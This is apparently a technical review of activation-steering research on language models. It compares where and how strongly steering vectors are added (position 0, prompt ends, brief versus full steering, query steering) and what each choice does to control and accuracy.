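To test a vector, they gave the model only the BOS token and *z* and generated text by always taking the most probable token. They scored the result with BLEU-4, which measures how much two texts overlap in runs of up to four words and reaches 100 when the texts are identical. The test set had 256 sentences of 5 to 128 words, drawn equally from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia.

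Subramani and colleagues added the steering vector *z* either at every time step or only at the first one. The model starts from the BOS token alone, so the first time step is position 0.

| Where the vector enters | Every time step | First time step only |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward block | 100.0 | 99.25 |
| All layers, after both blocks | 100.0 | 91.72 |

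In a middle layer, editing only position 0 worked almost as well as editing every token. After the first word, the model could get information about the sentence only by attending to position 0 or from the words it had already written. Within a head, position 0 passes the same value to every later token, so that value alone cannot specify a different word for each token. The model presumably combines it with information that changes along the sentence, such as the position and the words so far.

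This experiment has no prompt, so position 0 is both the usual place of the attention sink and the position from which the model predicts its first word. The scores don't show how much each role contributes.

The choice of layer matters most at the two ends of the model. When the vector was added at every time step, scores stayed above 95 for injection points from the first layer's feed-forward block to the eleventh's. Adding it to the token embeddings gave only 33.99, and adding it after the last feed-forward block gave 6.29. The 6.29 makes sense because a vector added there makes the same words more likely at every position, which can't produce a sentence. At position 0 alone, a vector added after the last attention block could change only the first word, since no later attention block would carry its effect to other tokens.

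Training can make *z* very large, which may explain why position 0 scores highly despite the shielding effect of massive activations (the first token in this model has an entry of about 3,000). Subramani and colleagues trained the single-layer vectors with a learning rate of 1. Their optimiser, Adam, typically changes each entry by no more than about the learning rate per step, so 500 steps could give *z* a norm of up to about 14,000. For the all-layer vectors they used a learning rate of 0.01, which limits the norm to about 140 and may partly explain why those vectors did worse at position 0. They describe *z* as a small perturbation but don't give its norm.

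### How much one vector can hold

The vector needs most of its 768 dimensions. When Subramani and colleagues restricted it to 576 dimensions, the score fell to 93.93. It fell to 83.29 with 384 dimensions and to 43.43 with 192. The drop was largest for long sentences.

Recovering a sentence also depends partly on the model's knowledge of English. Sentences from books were easier to recover than the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, and random tokens were the hardest. The relative gap between random tokens and the other texts was larger when the vector was added only at the first time step, so an edit at position 0 seems to depend more on the model's ability to guess the next word from the previous ones.

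Subramani and colleagues also tried placing trained vectors in front of the text as extra input tokens, instead of adding one to the BOS token partway through the model. On the book sentences, one vector scored 81.7, ten scored 98.7 and fifty scored 98.5. In this small model, a single edit in a middle layer did better than a row of trained tokens at the front.

Larger models can do far more with one input vector. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that a single trained vector made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce texts of up to 1,568 tokens. This also worked for nearly 800 random tokens, so a vector at the front can store text the model could not have guessed.

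In these experiments, the model could still use the words already written to predict the next one. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) shows that a frozen model can also produce several correct tokens in a single forward pass. With no earlier output to use, the information must reach each position through the layers alone.

A vector at position 0 can encode a style as well as a sentence. Subramani and colleagues separately averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews and subtracted one average from the other. They added a multiple of this difference to the vector of a single review and inserted the sum at the first time step only. With a multiple of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". In the positive-to-negative direction, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitterness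 with a multiple of 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" with a multiple of 2.

### Getting a vector from two short prompts

Activation addition needs no training. Alexander Turner and colleagues describe it in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, and most of their experiments use GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and keeps 1,600 numbers per token. To make the model more loving, they proceed in four steps:

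1. They run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", padding the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. They record the state of every token just before a chosen layer, here layer 6.
3. They subtract the states for "Hate" from the states for "Love", position by position, and multiply the result by a strength, here 5.
4. They run the model on the user's prompt and add the result to its states before the same layer, starting from the front.

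The steering vector is therefore a short sequence of vectors, one for each position. GPT-2 splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so for the prompt "I hate you because" the pieces line up like this:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | BOS | I | hate | you | because |
| Added five times | BOS | Love | (space) | – | – |
| Subtracted five times | BOS | H | ate | – | – |

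The model continued the prompt with "you're a coward" without the vector and "you're a wonderful person" with it. Turner and colleagues edit the states only while the model processes the prompt, and the KV cache carries the effect into the text that follows.

### Why the edit misses the first position

The table shows BOS in both the added and the subtracted row. Because of the causal mask, the state at position 0 is the same for every prompt that starts with this marker. If *h*₀ is this state and *c* is the strength, the edit at position 0 is

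*c*(*h*₀ − *h*₀) = 0

This holds for any pair of prompts, at any layer and any strength. When Turner and colleagues plotted the size of the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, the line for position 0 stayed at zero. So although the method starts at the front of the prompt, it edits the first words and leaves the attention sink at position 0 unchanged.

The same cancellation applies to any further tokens that the two prompts share at the start. One of the best-known examples uses "Intent to praise" minus "Intent to hurt" at a strength of 15. GPT-2 splits "Intent" into two tokens, so the prompts differ only at position 4. In the user's prompt, "I want to kill you because you're such a", the word at position 4 is "kill". The edit is therefore applied only at that word, and the model continued with "great actor" instead of an insult.

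Editing ordinary words can still have a large effect because they lack the massive activations that would otherwise dampen the edit. For the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a", Turner and colleagues added the vector for "weddings" minus a space at layer 16, with a strength of 1. This changed only the state of the first "I", yet it made "wedding" the most probable next word at the end of the prompt. The model had not generated anything yet, so the change must have travelled through attention.

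The wedding vector worked even when added at the first layer, but it worked best at layer 6. With the vector at layer 6, more than 90% of completions contained a word such as "wedding" or "bride", compared with about 2% without it. The vector barely changed how often the model's top guesses included the right answer to a set of factual questions.

Turner and colleagues generally showed the best of three completions, so their most striking examples are a favourable selection. In another model, Llama-13B, the vectors for love and praise worked, but those for anger, for avoiding talk of injuries and for moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome did not.

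### Adding an unpaired vector

Someone could also record the states for "Love" and add them without subtracting anything. Position 0 then does receive an edit, but it receives a multiple of its own state. If the strength is 10, the state *x* becomes

*x* + 10*x* = 11*x*

Normalisation removes the factor of 11, so each head in that layer computes the same key and value as before. The edit therefore doesn't change how later tokens attend to position 0 in that layer or what they receive from it.

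Enlarging the state makes a difference only once the model adds something to it. If a block adds *o*, the stream becomes 11*x* + *o* instead of *x* + *o*. This points in the same direction as *x* + *o*/11, so each later addition counts for one eleventh of its usual amount. In the middle layers, this should matter little at the first position, where massive activations already outweigh most of what the blocks add. It would matter more where a late layer cancels a massive entry. If the entry is normally 3,000 and the layer adds −3,000, the result is 0. With the edit, the entry would be 33,000, so the same addition would leave 30,000.

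Subtracting an unpaired vector at a strength of 1 makes the state at position 0 zero, and at a strength of 10 makes it −9*x*. At a strength of 10, the normalised state points in the opposite direction, apart from the learned constants, so its key no longer matches the queries it normally would. By this arithmetic, adding "Love" alone should leave the sink intact, but subtracting "Hate" alone should break it. There appears to be no published test of this prediction. Pairing the prompts avoids breaking the sink.

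When Turner and colleagues added the unpaired "Love" vector at layer 6 with a strength of 10, the completions of "I hate you because" were not loving. A more likely cause than the first position, judging by the arithmetic, is that the state for "Love" shares a great deal with the states of other words, and the edit multiplies this shared part by ten too. Subtracting the state for "Hate", or even for a space, removes much of it.

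*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) solves the same problem with averages. Its method takes the model's average activation over texts that have the desired property and subtracts the average over a sample of training text. It always adds the resulting vector at the last token of the prompt instead of at the front.

### Front, middle or end

Activation addition can also start later in the prompt. Turner and colleagues compared three places in "I went up to my friend and said", adding the vector for "wedding" minus a space at layer 6 with a strength of 1. The prompts "wedding" and a space each have one token after BOS, so the vector changes a single state at each place. They generated 100 completions for each place and counted words related to weddings.

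| Place of the vector | Wedding words per completion | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.70 | coherent |
| Middle | 0.81 | coherent |
| End | 0.87 | often incoherent |

The numbers rise from front to end, but they are too uncertain to establish Turner and colleagues' conclusion that later positions give stronger steering. If wedding words occurred independently of one another, the difference of 0.17 between front and end would have a standard error of about 0.13. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because a text that mentions a wedding once tends to do so again. The test also covers only one prompt, one vector, one layer and one strength.

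It does support the more modest conclusions that an edit to the first word is enough to bring up a topic that otherwise rarely appears in the model's output, and that an edit at the last token causes a kind of damage that edits at the other two places do not.

When the vector was added with a strength of 4 at the end of the prompt, on the word "said", the five most probable next words were "party", "ceremony", "dress", "with" and "photographer". These words would follow "wedding", but none of them makes sense after "said". A token's state contains the model's prediction of what comes next, so the vector carries the prediction of what follows "wedding" along with the topic. When the vector is added earlier in the prompt, the model doesn't generate anything directly from the edited state. That state affects later tokens through attention, but their own states still predict words that fit the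 sentence.

This may also explain why the mean-centring method can add its vector at the last token, because an average over many texts should contain much less of what follows any particular word. This is only a guess, since the two methods also differ in other ways.

None of the three places is position 0. The test compares ordinary words with one another, so it can't show whether the attention sink is a good or bad place for a steering vector.

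### Comparison with inserting the word

Turner and colleagues tested whether adding a vector for "weddings" at the front of a text only makes the model act as if the word were there. They measured perplexity on sentences about weddings and on unrelated ones. In one condition, they added the vector at layer 16 with a strength of 1. In the other, they put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence without editing the model's states. The table shows perplexity divided by that of the unedited model, so a number below 1 means better predictions.

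| Sentences | Vector | Inserted word |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The steering vector and the inserted word lowered perplexity on wedding sentences by similar amounts. On unrelated sentences, the vector barely changed perplexity, while the inserted word raised it by 13%. So the two edits are not equivalent, at least at this layer and strength.

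The comparison is weaker evidence about prompting in general, because putting "weddings" in front of an unrelated sentence makes an odd text, and a person who wanted the model to discuss weddings would write a proper instruction. When Turner and colleagues added the vector before layer 9, perplexity on unrelated sentences rose noticeably, as it did with the inserted word. Adding the vector between layers 10 and 17 helped with wedding sentences without harming the others, so some of its advantage comes from entering the model late.

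In a second experiment, Turner and colleagues tested whether the vector is just a rescaled word embedding. They took the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added ten times their difference at layer 20. The completions hardly became angrier. When they recorded the difference just before layer 2 instead, some completions were clearly angrier and others were friendly. The ordinary vector, recorded at layer 20, worked better than either, even when they scaled the layer 2 vector up to the same size. Much of the vector's effect therefore comes from how the layers process the word.

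### Random vectors and very large strengths

At a strength of 10, "Anger" minus "Calm" is much larger than the states it changes, so any vector of that size might alter the text. To check this, Turner and colleagues generated random vectors with the same norm as "Anger" minus "Calm" at each position. When they added these vectors at a strength of 1, the completions looked much like those of the unedited model. At a strength of 10, the text changed noticeably but remained about as coherent as before.

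They also measured how far each edit moved the model's next-word probabilities across dozens of prompts. The random vector moved them more than the anger vector did. A steering vector is therefore effective because it consistently favours certain words, not because it disturbs the model more than noise would.

Other comparisons also suggest that a steering vector's direction matters more than its size. The lowercase "anger" minus "calm" vector had little effect, although its norm is similar to that of the capitalised version. When Turner and colleagues added only some of the wedding vector's 1,600 entries, the number of wedding words grew fairly smoothly with the number of entries added. This is expected if direction matters, because a vector that keeps half its entries still points roughly the same way. If the entries are of similar size, its cosine similarity to the full vector is √0.5,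 or about 0.71.

Turner and colleagues added "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 with a strength of 2,000, and the model still wrote coherent text. At the same layer, a vector for talking constantly about weddings reduced the output to broken sentences at a strength of only 100, and they write that they don't know why.

A strength of 2,000 need not be worse than 100, because normalisation rescales the edited state before each block reads it. Suppose the vector has the same norm as the original state and is at right angles to it. The angle between the edited state and the vector is then about 6 degrees at a strength of 10, 0.6 degrees at 100 and 0.03 degrees at 2,000. Raising the strength beyond about 10 therefore barely changes the input to the blocks that read the edited state. At that strength, whatever the edited words contributed to the prompt is already lost from that layer on.

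The two results probably differ because the vectors cover different amounts of the prompt. "Anger" and "Calm" have two tokens each, so their vector overwrites only two tokens of a prompt several sentences long. The rest of the prompt keeps its own states, which the model can continue from. The wedding vector comes from "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Apart from the shared "I", where the difference is again zero, it covers nearly all of the eight-word prompt "I went up to my friend and said". At a strength of 100, it leaves the model almost nothing of that prompt to continue from.

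One could test this explanation by adding the wedding vector at strength 100 to the front of a prompt several sentences long. If coverage is what matters, the text should stay coherent, and the anger vector should break the text on a prompt of only two or three words, even at a strength far below 2,000.

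## Steering only the start of the response

Prefix Steering adds a steering vector to only a few tokens around the start of a model's response. Zhu and Zhu compare it with full steering, which adds the vector at every generated token. Despite its name, the method begins at the last token of the prompt rather than at the first position, so it does not edit the attention sink. One-token steering changes only that last prompt token, from which the model predicts the first token of its response. Five-token steering also changes the first four tokens of the response.

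*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), by other researchers, also adds a vector only at the last prompt token, to change how a model answers when the user has suggested a wrong answer. It chooses the layer and strength by their effect on the next token. Zhu and Zhu wanted to know whether such a brief edit can also control the rest of a long response.

An ordinary instruction appears only in the prompt, but the model follows it for hundreds of words. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, describe prompting as a complicated form of activation steering and report that existing steering methods consistently perform worse than prompting. Zhu and Zhu therefore began by working out when an edit to one token can have the same effect as adding a word.

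### One edited token in place of an added word

If a user adds the word "politely" to the end of a prompt, later tokens can attend to one more token in every head. Zhu and Zhu prove that, within a single head, editing the original last token instead can change a later token's output in exactly the same way.

Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the exponentials of the attention scores of the original last token and the added word, and let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be their values. Together, the two tokens add *A*₁ + *A*₂ to the softmax total and *A*₁*v*₁ + *A*₂*v*₂ to the weighted sum of values. One edited token contributes the same if

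- the exponential of its new score is *A*₁ + *A*₂, and
- its new value is (*A*₁*v*₁ + *A*₂*v*₂) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂).

For example, let the exponentials be 2 for the last token, 1 for "politely" and 7 for all other tokens combined. With the word in the prompt, the last token gets 20% of the attention and "politely" gets 10%. Without the word, the edited token needs an exponential of 3, so its score has to rise by the logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. It then gets 30% of the attention. To keep the head's output the same, its value must be two thirds *v*₁ and one third *v*₂.

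Moving the token's state a third of the way towards the state of "politely" gives the right value, but it also changes the token's score, usually by the wrong amount. The score then has to be corrected by moving the state along a direction that affects only the key. The theorem requires at least one such direction to affect the score for the given query. A head in a large model has thousands of such directions, so this condition should be easy to meet.

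The other assumptions are much stricter. The proof covers one head in one layer, keeps the query and all other states fixed, and leaves out normalisation and position encoding. In a real model, adding "politely" also changes the queries and states of later tokens.

All the heads in a layer also read the same edited state, and an edit that works for one may not work for another. Zhu and Zhu construct an example with two heads, each of which an edit could match exactly if it were the only head. The target output for both heads is about −0.42, but the lowest output that one shared edit can give them both is about −0.28. In other cases the heads' errors cancel when the model combines their outputs, so the layer's output can match the target even though the individual heads' outputs don't.

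### Why the match fades

An edit that has the same effect as the added word for one query may not have the same effect for the next. "Politely" has its own key, so a later token can attend more to it without attending more to its neighbour. The edited token has a single key for both its original content and the edit, so a later token can't attend more to one without attending more to the other.

Suppose the new query a few words later raises the score of "politely" by 1 and changes no other score. If the word is in the prompt, its exponential rises from 1 to 2.72 and its share of attention from 10% to 23%. With the edit instead, the edited token still has 30% of the attention and a third of its value still comes from "politely", so the head receives 10% of the word's value rather than the 23% it should receive.

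The match still holds if the new query changes neither the difference between the scores of "politely" and the original last token nor the amount by which the edit raises the last token's score. In a head whose queries have 128 entries, the query can therefore change in at least 126 independent directions without breaking the match. For other changes, the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the queries that meet both conditions.

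Longer instructions and more steered tokens make the match harder to guarantee, because each token adds a key. The match is guaranteed only if the query keeps scoring all these tokens in the same proportions. With *m* added prompt tokens and *k* steered ones, up to *m* + *k* of the query's 128 directions can become unsafe, meaning that a change along them might break the match. One token of each kind makes at most 2 directions unsafe, while a ten-token instruction with 128 steered tokens could make all 128 unsafe, so that any change in the query might break the match.

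Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, using the model's real attention, with normalisation and position encoding. The number of safe directions fell as they added prompt tokens or steered tokens. When they fitted a vector to one query, the error was close to zero for that query and grew as they moved the query in unsafe directions. The errors also tended to be larger with more tokens of either kind. Steering more positions therefore doesn't imitate a prompt better, at least at the level of attention.

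The vectors constructed in the proof depend on the exact prompt and query, so they have little practical use. Zhu and Zhu's other experiments used an ordinary steering vector, the difference between the model's average states on two sets of examples. In a safety test, this vector pointed partly in the same direction as the constructed one at every layer they measured. This connects the two only loosely, and the theorem does not prove that ordinary vectors work when applied briefly.

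### Trading positions for strength

If a vector works at many positions, one can try adding it at a single position with greater strength. Suppose full steering uses strength *λ*. Zhu and Zhu derive the strength that one position needs:

*β*\* = *λ* × (total attention on the steered positions) / (attention on the chosen position)

If the steered positions together receive 0.30 of a later token's attention and the chosen one receives 0.05, steering only the chosen position needs six times the strength to change the head's output by the same amount. If adding the vector at strength 1 changes a token's value by *d*, steering all the positions at strength *λ* changes the output by 0.30*λd*, and steering only the chosen one at strength *β* changes it by 0.05*βd*. These are equal when *β* = 6*λ*.

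The rule is exact if the edit leaves the attention weights unchanged, which happens when the change in the key is at right angles to the query. Otherwise the stronger edit also changes the attention much more. Suppose each unit of strength raises a steered token's score by 0.5, and *λ* is 1:

| | Steer all positions at strength 1 | Steer one position at strength 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention before the edit | 0.30 | 0.05 |
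| Attention after the edit | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Vector's contribution to the output | 0.41*d* | 3.08*d* |

The single edit is now more than seven times too strong. If each unit of strength lowered the score by 0.5 instead, the single edit would be about 13 times too weak. The error bound that Zhu and Zhu prove contains the squares of both strengths, so concentrating an edit on one token can make the rule much less accurate.

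One test of the rule compared a single steered token with 128 steered positions at a strength of 0.1. Of the strengths tried, the one the rule predicted gave the smallest average difference in attention output.

The right strength also changes as the response grows. If all steered tokens receive equal attention, a single steered token needs 10 times the strength to match 10 steered tokens and 100 times to match 100, so no fixed strength can match full steering at both lengths. Full steering also adds the vector directly to the token that is making the next prediction. The rule leaves out this effect because it uses the same query for that token in both cases. Zhu and Zhu therefore chose the strengths for their main experiments by testing them.

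According to the formula, a single edit would need the least strength at an attention sink. If the sink receives 0.8 of all attention, the edit would need only 1.25 times the strength used to steer every position. But the derivation leaves out normalisation, and the first token's massive activations reduce the effect of vectors added there. The experiments steer the end of the prompt, where this problem does not arise.

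### Brief steering, full steering and prompting

The main comparison covers Qwen3 1.7B and 14B, and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. Zhu and Zhu measured control (how often the model shows the desired behaviour) and capability (its accuracy on an exam).

| Task | Desired behaviour | Inputs for control | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuse, or give only harmless help | Harmful requests | MMLU-Pro |
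| Sentiment | Clearly positive response | Negative film-review sentences | MMLU-Pro |
| Politeness | Respectful response | Impolite messages | MMLU-Pro |
| Boxed answer | Final line with the answer in a LaTeX box | Maths problems | MATH-500 |
| Plain answer | Final line with the answer in plain text | Maths problems | MATH-500 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 maths problems. Another language model judged whether each response showed the desired behaviour.

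For additive steering, Zhu and Zhu tried vectors 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times as long as the average state in the chosen layer. If the vector is at right angles to a state of average length, adding it turns the state by about 0.6, 6, 45 and 84 degrees, respectively. They also used COAST, which keeps a state's length fixed and turns it to a chosen angle from the steering direction while disturbing other features as little as possible.

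For each model, task and method, the layer and steering strength were chosen using 50 examples, to get as much control as possible while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score. Brief and full steering used the same layer.

Zhu and Zhu plot the resulting scores but don't tabulate them, so the 80% threshold is the only exact capability figure. In the plots, steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of full steering's control and lost less accuracy. For safety in OLMo 3 7B, steering a short prefix kept most of the control, while steering for longer added a little more control but lost more accuracy. Raising the steering strength partly made up for steering fewer tokens. With full steering, raising the strength improved safety little and reduced capability substantially.

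Full steering gave stronger control than brief steering in some cases. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control on safety and plain answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the two answer formats differ because models already tend to put maths answers in a box, so an instruction to write plain text has to overcome that tendency. The prompts were also very short, such as "Respond with clearly positive sentiment", and more detailed ones might have done better.

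The results for answer formats are the best evidence that the effect of a brief edit can last. The model had up to 4,096 tokens to solve each problem, and the judge accepted a response only if its last line had the right form. Steering only the first one or five tokens still affected that line after the reasoning in between.

Zhu and Zhu also compared brief steering with methods that vary the steering strength during the response. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) had already proposed steering strongly at first, to start a chain of reasoning, and then fading the vector out. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu tested a linear fade, an exponential fade, and two methods that set the strength at each token from the model's current state or predictions. Several of these methods gave more control than brief steering, but none consistently improved both control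 and capability.

The exponential fade is much closer to full steering than to a single edit. Its strength falls by a factor of *e* every 128 tokens, so over a 512-token response it adds as much in total as steering 126 tokens at full strength, compared with five for five-token steering.

The strengths tested in the comparison differ by factors of ten, so the best strength for full steering may lie between two of them. The method would then look worse than it is. An experiment with trained vectors shows how much a smaller change in strength can matter.

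### Trained vectors at the front and end of the prompt

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains vectors for use on a few prompt tokens. Each vector makes a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. Training sets the vector's strength as well as its direction, so nobody has to search for a good strength afterwards.

A test with ten concepts compared different places to apply the vector. The concept score measures how well the answer includes the concept. The overall score also reflects whether the answer follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and the table gives the overall score first.

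| Tokens steered | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and whole response | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First four of the prompt | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Last four of the prompt | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |

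With four tokens to steer, the end of the prompt worked better than the front in all three models. This agrees with the wedding test in GPT-2-XL, where the vector produced the most wedding words at the end of the prompt. The trained vectors did not bring the loss of coherence seen there, perhaps because the training examples were complete, well-formed answers. Splitting the four tokens between both ends gave the best overall scores. (Each figure is the best from a range of training settings, so small differences mean little.)

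Bao and colleagues then ran a larger test, with 500 concepts for the Gemma models and 100 for Qwen. These are the overall scores for their best training method:

| Method | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Prompt and whole response | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

Steering only the first four tokens worked better than steering all of them in each model, but results varied so much between concepts that only the difference in Qwen is clearly larger than chance would produce. In Gemma2-9B, prompting worked far better than either steering method.

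The difference in capability was much larger. On a small set of school maths problems, the unsteered Qwen model scored 97.0%. It scored 79.2% with four steered prompt tokens and 6.9% with full steering. But when Bao and colleagues halved the strength of full steering, accuracy rose to 77.6%. A twofold change in strength can therefore determine whether the model is usable, and the strengths Zhu and Zhu tested were more than a factor of two apart. Part of the advantage they found for brief steering could come from this wide spacing.

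Bao and colleagues warn that vectors made for full steering don't simply carry over to steering only a few prompt tokens, because the best directions for the two uses differ. Yet Zhu and Zhu got good results from ordinary difference vectors. This may be because they steer broad traits such as refusal and politeness, whereas Bao and colleagues steer specific content. Ordinary difference vectors score only about 0.3 on such content on the same benchmark, even with full steering. Zhu and Zhu also chose a new strength for each steering length instead of reusing the one from full steering.

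### Altered states or the text already written

A brief edit can keep affecting the output through the steered token's altered keys and values in the KV cache, or through the words it has already changed. Zhu and Zhu do not determine which matters more.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, provide evidence that the text alone can have a large effect on a model's output. They trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to maths problems. Each vector acted on the output of one layer, at every token, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

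A steering vector added at the last layer can't change any stored key or value, because no attention block comes after it. It can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely, so any lasting effect must come through the tokens the model writes.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector raised average accuracy on six maths tests from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half the gain from training the whole model. Its largest effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the response. Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. An opening such as "To solve this problem" presumably starts the model on a careful solution, which it continues without further steering.

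In Llama3.1-8B, the favoured opening was "Step", and the effect was weaker. When the model always chose the most probable token, supplying "Step" worked better than using the vector. Sinii and colleagues think this is because the supplied word acts only once, while the vector pushes in the same direction at every token and so disturbs later steps.

The opening word does not explain all of steering's effect. In the Qwen model, a vector at layer 14 reached 40.0%, a gain of 25.7 points. "To" alone would account for about 40% of that gain. The rest need not come from a lasting internal state, because the vector was applied at every token and could keep influencing the model directly.

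Stored states can at least start an effect. When Bao and colleagues steered only the first four tokens of a prompt, the vector could affect the first word of the response only through attention, as in the wedding example. But once the concept appears in the response, the text already generated can help keep it there.

The opening "Sorry" may be enough to explain the refusals. The answer formats are harder to explain through the text, because most of a maths solution doesn't need to mention how its last line should look. The altered state of the steered token may have carried the format information to that line. That token would be one among up to several thousand, but models can follow ordinary formatting instructions, whose words are also a small share of the tokens. The text could still contain clues, for example if the steered model announced the format at the beginning or avoided LaTeX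 throughout its solution.

Swapping the text and the stored states would separate the two explanations. A steered model and an unsteered model would each write the first 200 tokens of a solution. In one condition, the model would continue from the steered text, with all keys and values recomputed without the vector. In the other, it would continue from the unsteered text, with the vector added at the last prompt token. If the plain answer format appeared only in the first condition, the text would be causing it, and if it appeared only in the second, the altered states would be. The format could also appear in both, since either cause might be enough by itself.

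## What steering every position costs, and when it is needed

Zhu and Zhu found that steering one to five tokens can often control a whole response, yet many methods add their vector at every token the model generates, which *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes as common practice. Steering every token can greatly reduce accuracy, partly because it changes what each new token attends to. It helps most when the prompt and the vector have opposing effects.

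### Why many methods steer every token

Contrastive activation addition is a widely used method of this kind. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) add a vector at every position after the user's prompt and nowhere else. They build the vector from hundreds of pairs of multiple-choice questions. The two questions in a pair differ only in the answer letter at the end, which matches the desired behaviour in one and its opposite in the other. The vector is the difference between the model's states at that letter, averaged over all the pairs.

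Averaging over so many pairs removes most of the word-specific detail that remains in a vector from a single pair, as in activation addition. The averaged vector isn't tied to one place in a text, so there is little reason to expect it to work at one position in particular, and it can generally steer the model towards one kind of output. Adding it repeatedly also seems natural for the behaviours being steered, such as sycophancy, hallucination and refusal, which a model could show or drop at any point in an answer.

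This suggests that steering many positions will work, but it doesn't show that steering fewer will fail. The multiple-choice tests can't show whether fewer would be enough, because they measure the probability of a single answer letter. In Llama 2 13B Chat, for example, the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction by humans) raised the probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Steering one position might have been enough for that. In longer answers, Panickssery and colleagues found that large steering strengths made the text worse, so they limited the range of strengths.

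### When a steered query moves attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, explain part of the cost for methods that add a vector to a head's queries instead of to the residual stream. If the query *q* becomes *q* + *λr*, the attention score of a token with key *k* changes by

*λ*(*r*·*k*) / √*d*

where *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax ignores any change that is the same for all tokens. Attention therefore stays as it was exactly when *r*·*k* has the same value for every token the head can read, which means that *r* is at right angles to every difference between two keys. Otherwise some tokens gain attention at the expense of others.

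Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a few tokens it needs and 20% to the rest. If the vector lowers the scores of the needed tokens by 1 relative to the others, their share falls to about 60%.

An edit to the first token's key can't change how a head divides attention among the other tokens in the same layer. A query edit can change every ratio between attention weights at once, but only for the token whose query is edited. The KV cache doesn't store queries, so the next token's query in that layer isn't edited directly unless that token is steered too. Steering every token disturbs every token's attention, while after brief steering, later tokens attend using queries that have changed only indirectly.

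### What the lost attention costs

To measure the loss, Luo and colleagues identified each head's focus tokens, the smallest set that receives 80% of its attention, usually about 15 tokens or fewer. They then steered LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct towards power-seeking while it worked on ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the focus tokens lost attention, counting each head at each generated token as one case.

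| Attention lost by the focus tokens | Ordinary vector | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 percentage points | 31% | 10% |
| At least 15 points | 22% | 4% |
| At least 25 points | 10% | 1% |

Such a loss can make the model reply that information is missing when the question includes it. For example, one maths problem states that a pizza delivery costs $15, but the steered model replied that the cost was not provided. With a somewhat stronger vector, 11 of 100 answers contained this kind of error, and accuracy fell from 75% to 53%. With the corrected vector, one answer did, and accuracy was 70%.

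Removing everything in the vector that moves attention is not a workable correction, because query steering itself works by moving attention. When Luo and colleagues removed the directions behind just 20% of the variation among keys, most of the steering effect disappeared.

The key-orthogonal correction is more selective. It compares the keys of focus tokens with those of other tokens on 4,000 ordinary examples and finds the main directions in which they differ. It then removes the steering vector's components along those directions, but only in the 20% of heads where the vector is most likely to draw attention away from focus tokens. Attention can still shift from one focus token to another. The first two rows below measure the steered behaviours, and the others measure general ability.

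| Test | Unsteered | Ordinary vector | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Corrigibility, rated from 1 to 4 | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

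The correction recovers about 88% of the average loss in ability and keeps almost all of the steering effect. The shorter length of the corrected vectors doesn't explain this recovery. When Luo and colleagues only shortened the vectors in the same heads to match that length, the average score on common sense and maths was 36.4, compared with 62.6 for the corrected vectors, with nearly the same steering effect.

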